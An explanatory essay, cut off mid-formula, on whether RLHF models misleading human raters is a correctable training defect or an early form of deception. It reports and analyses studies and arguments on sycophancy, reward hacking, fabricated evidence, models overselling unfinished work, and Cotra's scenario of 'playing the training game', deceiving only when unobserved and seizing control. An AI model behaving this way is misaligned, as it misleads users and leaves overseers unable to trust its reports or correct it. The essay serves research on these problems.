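# The case that fooling human raters is a bounded and correctable training defect

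## What the claim says and how human ratings train a model

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. The model can then write fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers the model has written and developers train it toward the kind of answer those people prefer.

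The rater, who compares the answers, can reward only what he or she notices. If a wrong answer reads better than a right one, the rater may prefer it, and training will then produce more answers like it. As a result, an assistant can learn to praise a weak essay, agree with a mistaken opinion, or state a guess as a fact. Researchers call agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. Rater exploitation is the broader fault of gaining approval through features that make an answer look better than it is, with or without any intention to mislead.

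People who study rater exploitation disagree about what kind of problem it is. On the defect view, it is a bounded training fault with no plan behind it, and ordinary engineering can correct it through better raters, clearer scoring instructions, automatic checks and training for honesty. On the precursor view, it is an early form of deception that could become catastrophic in more capable systems. If a model flatters its users, a developer who holds the defect view retrains it, measures again and moves on once measured flattery drops. On the precursor view, the same drop is ambiguous, because the retraining may only have taught the model to flatter in ways the measurement misses.

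### How a comparison becomes a reward

RLHF rarely starts from a raw pre-trained model. In May 2025, OpenAI explained how it updates the model behind ChatGPT, in an account that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained base model and trains it further on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before the comparisons begin.

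To illustrate the steps, suppose a user tells a model that one person in a hundred has a certain disease, that a test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and that he tested positive. He asks how likely he is to have the disease. The right answer is about 8%. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and the test catches 9 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only 9 of the 108 positive results come from people with the disease.

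The developer samples several answers from the policy, which is the name for the language model in training. Answer A gives the correct 8%, with two lines of bare arithmetic. Answer B gives 90%. It explains that the test is 90% accurate, acknowledges that the news must be worrying, and lists sensible questions for a doctor. A rater sees the two side by side, has a few minutes, and picks one. Many raters will pick B, since 90% is the figure most people expect and nothing in the answer looks like a mistake. Say that 70 raters out of 100 do so. (In practice a developer collects only one or a few judgments on each pair, and pools them across a great many similar pairs.)

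Asking a person about every answer during training would be far too slow. The developer therefore trains a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

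P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as B's score rises further above A's. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the comparisons. In the example, a 70% preference for B corresponds to a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. Because the calculation includes no measure of whether an answer is true, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer above the right one by that amount.

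The reward model also scores answers to prompts that no rater has seen, using whatever features separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. If those features include a confident tone or agreement with the user, they will earn reward on those prompts too. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) report in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that the reward model learned during RLHF often rewards sycophancy.

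Next comes the training of the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is a proxy reward: the number that training raises, as distinct from true quality, which is how good the answer is by the standard the developer cares about. A policy that chased the score without limit would soon produce text that no longer resembled anything the raters had judged, so developers subtract a penalty. The policy then maximises

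average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the policy's answers. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

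If the starting model gave the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, and for simplicity gave no others, the formula yields these results:

| β | Chance of the wrong answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 0.70 |

At the weakest penalty shown, a 70 to 30 preference among raters produces a policy that is wrong 95% of the time. Real training runs involve far more possible answers and usually stop short of the mathematical optimum, but they push the policy in the same direction.

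The last column matters to the dispute between the two views because it shows that the penalty strongly discourages bizarre tactics but only weakly discourages ordinary, plausible errors. A policy that always gave the wrong answer would have a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.4), about 0.92, because the starting model already made that mistake four times in ten. A policy that always gave an answer the starting model would produce once in a million tries, such as a threat against the rater, would have a divergence of about 13.8.

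Suppose instead that every rater can see that A is right, but three in ten press the wrong button by accident. The raters still split 70 to 30, but the gap of 0.85 now favours the right answer. With β at 0.5, training cuts the chance of the wrong answer from 40% to 11%. Collecting more ratings helps here because it makes the majority for A more certain, whereas in the original case it would only have made the reward model more certain of the wrong answer.

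### The defect view in five premises

The statement "It is just a training defect" contains at least five claims, and each could be true while another is false.

1. The rating errors are unsystematic. Raters make mistakes, but the mistakes do not lean in a direction that training can learn. A developer can test this by having trusted experts redo a sample of the labels and looking for a pattern in the disagreements.
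2. Better supervision shrinks the errors. Give raters more time, expertise or tools, or replace their judgment with an automatic check, and the policy misleads less often. The test is to change the supervision, hold the rest of the training fixed, and measure.
3. The errors do not outgrow the fixes as models improve. This takes a comparison across generations of models, on tasks that become harder to check as the models take on more.
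4. The learned habit stays where it was learned. A model that picked up flattery in conversation does not thereby become more likely to cheat at programming or to tamper with its own tests.
5. No strategic intent lies behind the behaviour. The model does not mislead its evaluator as a means to an end, in a way that adapts to whether and how someone is checking. An experimenter can vary the signs of oversight and see whether the behaviour follows them.

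The claim that the defect is bounded depends mainly on the third and fourth premises, and the claim that it is correctable on the second and third. The list is a reconstruction. No one cited below sets out all five premises, and most defend two or three.

"Unsystematic" in the first premise has two senses. It can describe the raters' errors, meaning that they are random, so knowing how one label went wrong doesn't help predict how the next will. It can also describe the model's misleading behaviour, meaning that no goal organises it. The medical example shows that the second sense can apply without the first. The raters' errors are not random, since 70 people in 100 make the same one. But a model that learns from them to answer 90% is giving the kind of answer that training reinforced, and it need not aim to fool anyone.

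The first premise requires raters' errors to be random, and showing that models do not scheme does nothing to establish that. If the errors are random, the second premise needs little further argument, because collecting more labels counts as better supervision. If raters share the same errors, the second premise can still hold, but only where the mistake can be detected by an expert, a colleague with a calculator, or a program that runs the code.

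Neither sense is enough for the third premise. A search for high scores can turn up new things that raters overrate even if the policy has no goals, and random labels don't help much if the tasks become so hard that the majority of raters is no longer right. The fourth premise does require that the policy not have approval as a goal, since a policy that pursued approval as an end would pursue it wherever it was available. But that is not sufficient, because habits also carry over from one setting to another. The fifth premise is a claim about goals, so evidence that raters share biases cannot refute it.

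### Who has argued for it

Much of the support for the defect view comes from vocabulary more than argument. When OpenAI published its 2025 account of how an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, Willison likened it to the postmortems engineers write after an outage, but for "an AI personality bug". Calling the behavior a bug implies that engineers can find it, fix it and write it up.

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, published on the forum LessWrong, gives a fuller argument through a fictional character, Simplicia, who is hopeful about current methods. She debates Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Simplicia grants that errors in human ratings could in principle favour a model that games its training. But she points to experiments in which researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. The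 networks still did well, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings would not likewise cause a small loss of performance "rather than ... death".

Her evidence is about errors that leave the right answer as the most common label, but her conclusion is about biased ratings. In the medical example the most common label is wrong, so the condition that protected the digit-readers does not hold. A commenter on Davis's dialogue made this objection by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the pessimistic position, who says human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the model that best predicts their ratings also predicts their errors. Davis replied that he did not think he properly understood the point yet, and that how likely training is to produce such a model seemed to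 him a complicated empirical question.

Simplicia's other arguments do not depend on random errors. One concerns a robotics experiment that Amodei and colleagues reported in 2017, in which a network rewarded by human feedback learned to place a robot hand between the camera and a ball so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. Simplicia accepts this as a case of training the wrong thing, but notes that the system learned entirely by reinforcement. Language models get most of their abilities from pre-training, and RLHF then adjusts them while the KL penalty keeps them near a familiar starting point. She expects "some amount of sycophancy" from this and considers it a problem, though a much less frightening one than a model that threatens or bribes its raters, which would be far from the starting model. The arithmetic above supports her on threats, but it also shows that the penalty offers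 little protection against mistakes the starting model already makes.

Simplicia argues, on the question of intent, that RLHF algorithms make a model behave more like whatever earned reward in the past, which differs from building a system that plans how to get reward. Her example of correction is a video-game agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge of a level because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to teach the agent to go for it. She defends something close to the second and fifth premises, but only for a limited time, since she says that humans will at some point be out of the loop. She also says she is not confident in any of this, and Davis, who wrote both parts, need not agree with either.

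Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a narrower case in 2023 in comments on Nina Rimsky's post *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Participants in a later discussion quote the comments as his. Rimsky had raised and lowered the sycophancy of a Meta chat model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Another researcher praised the method for reducing sycophancy further than Meta's own training had. Greenblatt guessed that Meta had never tried to train against obvious sycophancy, and that it would go away if someone did. When a reader objected that RLHF tends to increase sycophancy, he proposed instructing the raters to avoid it, showing them good and bad examples, and training on prompts where it is likely to come up.

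He also guessed at the cause. Pre-trained models without RLHF are already sycophantic when prompted to act as assistants, so the increase under RLHF might be an indirect effect and not something that raters directly reward. The reward model may learn to recognise a normal assistant's answer, and normal assistants on the internet are sycophantic, or the effect may be roughly noise. In that case, he wrote, the finding might show "a specific quirk" and no general problem with RLHF. However, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found that people are more likely to prefer an answer when it matches the user's views, which counts against this guess.

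The recipe could work even if the guess about the cause is wrong. Greenblatt limited his claim for it to blatant sycophancy that ordinary people can recognise, and said explicitly that the argument did not extend to subtle cases. He also proposed that anyone arguing that human feedback is failing should show that raters with AI assistance do not notice the bad behaviour, and that obvious countermeasures, such as telling raters to look out for it, do not help. This is a fair test of the second premise, but it barely tests the third, because what raters can notice today is weak evidence of what they will be able to notice in a more capable model's work.

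### The precursor view

The best-known statements of the opposing view are older than ChatGPT. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes an AI catastrophe he considered more realistic than the stock picture of a malicious system suddenly overpowering humanity. In the first of its two parts, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, but what they can measure drifts away from what they want. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to train it to help that person work out what is true. As such systems take over more of the economy, the gap slowly widens, and people lose the ability to notice it or do anything about it.

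The first part of *What failure looks like* describes rater exploitation on the scale of a society. It doesn't require a machine with intentions, and it could happen while all five premises except the third held. The second part does involve something like goals. Training tests many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. Some of these may tend to expand their own influence, since behaving well is a good way to gain influence while somebody is checking. Such patterns could come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown once the checks weaken.

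In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra connected the danger directly to human ratings. She imagined a company that trains one powerful model on a wide variety of difficult tasks, such as software development, novel-writing and forecasting, and rewards it largely through human feedback, a method she called "human feedback on diverse tasks". She assumed that this method would scale to very capable systems, that companies would be racing one another, and that their safety effort would consist mostly of rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad.

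Cotra argued that a model good at all those tasks would also come to understand its own situation, including how its training works and what its raters believe. Raters make mistakes, so the honest answer will sometimes not be the one that earns the highest reward. A model that works out what will score well and does it will earn more reward than one that is always honest. Cotra called this "playing the training game". As long as people can check the model's work and correct it, playing the game looks almost the same as being helpful. Once the model operates at a scale and speed that people cannot follow, taking control away from them may be the surest way to get high reward, or whatever else it has come to pursue.

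Cotra's discussion of corrections directly challenges the defect view. If the developer catches the model deceiving a rater and penalises it, the penalty might teach honesty, but it might also teach the model to deceive only when it will not be caught. Either outcome would improve the developer's measurements equally. A good record of repairs is therefore weak evidence for the second premise unless there is independent reason to believe the fifth. Her argument is conditional, as its title shows, and she did not claim that no countermeasure could work.

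The two views differ less about what causes the problem than about how it will develop, and Greenblatt is the clearest example. In April 2026 he published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on giving long and difficult tasks to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He reported that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. He attributed this to a jumble of learned habits, caused mainly by poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, rather than to coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. He gave about 70% odds that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and about 45% that it would be virtually gone.

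So far this could be the defect view, but Greenblatt also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result. He wrote that the problem would be catastrophic for humanity if nobody solved it. One route he gave, citing Cotra's essay, is that models could learn to pursue apparent success over longer and longer periods, and eventually tamper with the evidence people would later use to judge them. He roughly accepts much of the second premise, and the fifth for current models. He doubts the third premise where checking is hardest, and he does not expect the fifth to stay true by itself.

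The same doubt about checking came up in the comments on Davis's dialogue, where a reader replied as Doomimir. Simplicia had been reassured that researchers can study and fix the faults of today's models, and that this cycle had not yet failed. The reader asked how she would know if it had. Such a cycle usually breaks down because nobody notices the problem. If raters and developers share a false belief, they will reward a model for repeating it, and nobody will complain. If nobody has time to check citations, detailed ones will earn approval whether or not the cited works exist.

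Simplicia had cited a 2020 summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which human raters liked the summaries less once training had pushed the model too far from its starting point. The reader answered that the experimenters had judged the outcome by human ratings, so the experiment could not reveal errors that the judges shared. Detecting those errors requires an evaluation better than the training labels.

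## Measuring how often a model misleads its raters

An evaluation better than the training labels is possible wherever somebody already knows the right answers. An experimenter collects questions of that kind, has the model answer them before and after RLHF, and shows both sets of answers to raters. The raters know neither the correct answers nor which version of the model they are reading, and they work under a time limit like the ones people face when they produce training data. The experimenter then takes only the wrong answers and counts how many of them the raters approved:

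false positive rate = wrong answers approved / all wrong answers

If raters approve 40 of 100 wrong answers from the starting model and 58 of 100 from the trained one, training has made the model's mistakes harder to catch. The count does not depend on whether the model intends to mislead.

### Why approval alone cannot reveal the fault

It would be cheaper to record how many answers raters approve without checking which ones are right. But approval has two sources:

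approval = accuracy × share of right answers approved + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

Suppose a model starts out right half the time, and its raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Here are two things that training could do to it:

| | Accuracy | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
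| Model becomes more accurate | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Model becomes more convincing | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A developer who saw only raters' approval could not tell whether a model had improved or had learned to mislead them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, the same training also raised the frequency of weasel words by about 9.8% and of empty rhetoric by about 6.1%.

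The false positive rate is also easy to confuse with the share of approved answers that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls this share "false trust". In its experiment, high school graduates saw difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. False trust was 47.3% when participants saw the answer alone and 43.9% when they also saw an explanation arguing for it. The false positive rate, calculated from the paper's other figures, rose from about 53% to 58%. With the explanation, participants approved more answers of both kinds, but approvals rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the five-point rise could easily be chance, but it shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. False trust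 also falls whenever a model becomes more accurate, even if raters are no better at spotting its mistakes.

The false positive rate might also rise simply because raters have become more lenient toward all answers, including right ones. An experimenter can check this with the overall error rate, the share of all verdicts that are wrong. If half the answers are right and raters become equally more lenient toward both kinds, the extra mistakes on wrong answers cancel out the extra correct verdicts on right ones, and the overall error rate doesn't change.

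### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks to test whether ordinary RLHF would make a model better at fooling people when nobody intended it to, an outcome they called "unintended sophistry".

The first task was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Groups of three to five people without time limits had established the correct answers. The experimenters reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and write an argument for it. The second task was APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

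Wen and colleagues trained small models of about seven billion parameters each. For QuALITY they ran the training twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and once with a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human judgments of APPS programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had judged programs in a similar way, relying on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Results on the two easiest tests correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

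For the evaluation, 35 raters hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. All of them reported how confident they were that the answer or program was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts.

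| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the general reward model, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that true correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. Leniency alone cannot explain the error rates, because after training with the task-specific reward model, raters choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

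The experiment's headline increases, 24.1% on QuALITY (with the task-specific reward model) and 18.3% on APPS (programming), are the differences in the last column. They are in percentage points. Relative to their starting values, the false positive rates rose by 59% and 62%. These rates are shares of wrong answers, not of all answers, so for a model that is right 90% of the time, a rise of 24 points would add at most 2.4 approved mistakes per hundred answers.

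Wen and colleagues narrowed the denominator further, to questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly. On QuALITY, where each question had two options, both versions were arguing for the same wrong option, so any difference in the raters' verdicts has to come from the arguments. However, this comparison leaves out any question where training turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.

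The raters' comments help explain what had changed. Both versions of the QuALITY model made up evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model stayed consistent, and in one case a rater cited its fabricated statistics as a reason for agreeing. On APPS, the trained model's faulty programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so raters gave up reading the code and relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

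Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY with both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, did worse on the trained model's answers.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only when the answer was actually correct, and had raters judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had under the flawed rewards. Better supervision thus reduced the fault while the rest of the method stayed the same, as the second premise predicts. The results on detecting the fault afterwards were less encouraging. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had been almost perfect at flagging bad programs from a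 model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

### How many wrong answers a study needs

The evaluation took 150 hours of human work, and expense of this sort tempts experimenters to use small samples. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 40% to 58%, and the experimenter has *n* wrong answers from each version of the model. If the judgments are independent, the standard error of the difference is

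√(0.40 × 0.60 / n + 0.58 × 0.42 / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 18-point rise.

| Wrong answers per condition | Standard error | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 points | −1 to 37 points |
| 100 | 7.0 points | 4 to 32 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 8 to 28 points |

With 200 wrong answers per condition, the rise is clear, although its size is uncertain by a factor of three. With 50, the same observed rise is compatible with no effect. An experimenter who expects a rise of this size needs about 120 wrong answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it, while 50 would give a chance of about 45%. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluations of language models, can do this calculation before the experiment. A model that is right 80% of the time would have to answer 600 questions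 to produce 120 wrong answers.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, however. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data and for comparisons of models on the same questions. For example, ten raters might each judge 20 wrong answers from the starting model, and ten other raters might do the same for the trained model. If two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each model's 200 judgments then count as about 69 independent ones, and the interval runs from roughly 2 to 34 points.

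The study by Wen and colleagues is close to the middle row of the table, with about 100 shared wrong answers in each comparison. Treating those judgments as independent gives an interval of about 11 to 37 points for the 24.1-point rise and 5 to 32 for the 18.3-point rise. Wen and colleagues also compared each rater's error rate on the two versions, which removes the effect of some raters being more gullible than others. The p-values were 0.003 for both QuALITY settings and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten raters, so the QuALITY results are statistically solid and the programming result is borderline. These calculations only account for luck in the choice of questions and raters, not for possible problems with the training.

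### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question the experiment's evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the QuALITY training with the general reward model, using the original code. As in the original run, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. However, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

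When Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that the code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and uncut versions, and it judged about 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received none of the story and scored the model's argument from only the question, the two options and the argument itself. A policy trained this way usually can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, but the policy can still learn to guess and then argue well.

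They then repaired the setup by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model and prompting the policy to reason before answering. Giving the models the full story meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. After training, accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, and proxy reward and true quality now increased together.

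Chandna and colleagues conclude that missing information caused all of the reward hacking they reproduced, but their results don't quite support this. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story clearly explains most of the improvement. But they define reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, and that did not happen in this run, even though the information was missing again. The new model or the new prompts must therefore explain at least part of why the reward hacking disappeared, and the researchers did not test the two separately.

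They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows what the false positive rate would be in the repaired setup, and it can't be inferred from the higher accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 49% to 72% while its false positive rate rises from 40% to 65%. Raters would then approve a wrong answer in 18% of all cases, down from 20% before training, but each remaining mistake would be much more likely to get past them. Chandna and colleagues reply in effect that a policy has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. That is reasonable, but a reward model can favour both correct answers and persuasive arguments, and training would then increase both.

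The other two settings received less scrutiny. The task-specific reward model also had no access to the story, and Chandna and colleagues see no reason why it would not have the same problem, but they did not retrain with it. Each of their runs used eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. On APPS, they inspected the code and ran some small checks, finding that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the limit on program length could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They consider these faults less extreme than those on QuALITY. The re-examination therefore weakens the programming result least, though that result was also the weakest statistically.

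The original team did not accept that these were bugs. According to Chandna and colleagues, it considered the limited information part of the design, because real raters also work without all the facts. A person with a few minutes per answer cannot check a long article. The team also pointed out that it had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the published paper presents its method as standard practice without mentioning this design choice.

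The reply has some merit. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, so a rater with three minutes will miss most of the passage. But that rater can still search it for a quotation or a name and will sometimes catch an invented one, which a reward model without the passage can never do. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit and had help checking quotations. The training setup is therefore an extreme case of the poorly informed rater, and the size of the effect on QuALITY is a poor guide to what a well-run developer should expect.

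### How far the effect depends on the setup

Both sides accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and Chandna and colleagues add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The two sides disagree about how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters. The experiments suggest that its strength depends heavily on whether the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the model fooled raters much less. Accuracy improved by more than 20 points when the repaired setup gave the reward model the story.

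A separate experiment at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on school mathematics problems and had people check the solutions under time pressure. When the reward depended on correctness alone, the solutions became harder for people to check. The researchers then trained a model in two roles. The "helpful" role was rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller model found convincing, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the smaller model found convincing. During training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. However, the helpful solutions were correct less often than those of the model trained for correctness alone.

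This mostly supports the defect view, because a developer can change how often raters are fooled by changing what the reward depends on. It also limits what the repair of the QuALITY experiment can prove. The missing story was in the dataset and the correct answers were already known, which made it possible to find and fix the fault. A developer training a model to assess a new scientific claim may have neither the missing information nor the correct answers, and would then be closer to the original setup than to the repaired one.

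## Telling random rating errors from shared biases

How far a developer can improve a reward depends partly on the kind of mistakes raters make. If the mistakes are random, as the first premise of the defect view holds, the developer only has to buy more labels.

Suppose that 70% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B if they were paying attention, and that one label in five then flips at random because somebody misclicks or gets tired. The recorded share for A is

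0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

A still wins. Its lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs (20/12)², or about 2.8, times as many labels to be as sure as before that A is ahead. The reward model's gap between the two answers falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Random flips cannot reverse a preference unless they affect more than half of the labels. They mostly act like a weaker reward, which a developer can partly offset with a smaller KL penalty. (Some distortion remains, because strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. A 90% preference becomes 74%.)

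In the medical example, by contrast, 70 raters in 100 choose the wrong answer. A majority vote among five such raters picks the wrong answer 84% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 picks it 98% of the time. With unlimited data, the reward model learns

score gap = difference in true quality + shared bias

If a correction deserves a score 0.5 higher than a flattering answer, but raters add 0.8 to the flattering answer for agreement, the reward model will score the flattering answer 0.3 higher, no matter how many labels the developer buys.

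Raters do not have to influence one another for this to happen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgments shift under stressful working conditions. The shifts average out if they are independent and centred on the rater's usual preference, but averaging does not remove them if the conditions push most judgments in the same direction for months. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have no results yet.

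### What raters reward by mistake

Real preference data does contain shared biases. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then predicted the workers' choices from those features alone. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

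The same researchers tested the bias more directly with 266 misconceptions. A user stated each one, and five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that explained the mistake and an answer that agreed with it persuasively. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Pooling the five votes helps wherever most workers are right, so it helps least with the hardest misconceptions.

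The reward model used for Claude 2 did worse in places, scoring the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time and, on the hardest misconceptions, above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Optimizing against the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The language model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which gives some support to Greenblatt's guess that raters do not cause all of the sycophancy.

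A drawback of counting agreement is that users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They examined hh-rlhf again, along with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

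| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserve it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like it. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims shows that this explanation still holds in some cases.

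Their audit also raises the possibility, missing from the first premise, that a reward model can learn from accurate labels to favor agreement itself. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who judge every pair correctly will usually choose the answer that agrees with the user. A reward model trained on those choices can then favor agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the raters' choices, so they could not say how often this happens.

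Presentation also sways raters. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared a human's comments on ableist sentences with an AI system's. The two were about equally accurate, but 43.9% of participants preferred the AI system's comments and 23.4% preferred the human's, which the researchers attribute to style and structure. Length also affects raters' judgments. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than people who read them, which suggests that some of a long answer's appeal comes from how it looks on the page.

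How people read may contribute. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that they reread an answer in about half of all trials, usually the one they later chose, but rarely went back to the prompt. A rater who has half forgotten the question may well miss that a polished answer fails to address it.

### How a bias in the labels reaches the policy

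Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias of this kind changes a model's behaviour. Let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. As explained earlier, the best policy under the usual training objective multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of this coefficient.) The chance of a sycophantic answer then changes by

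Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

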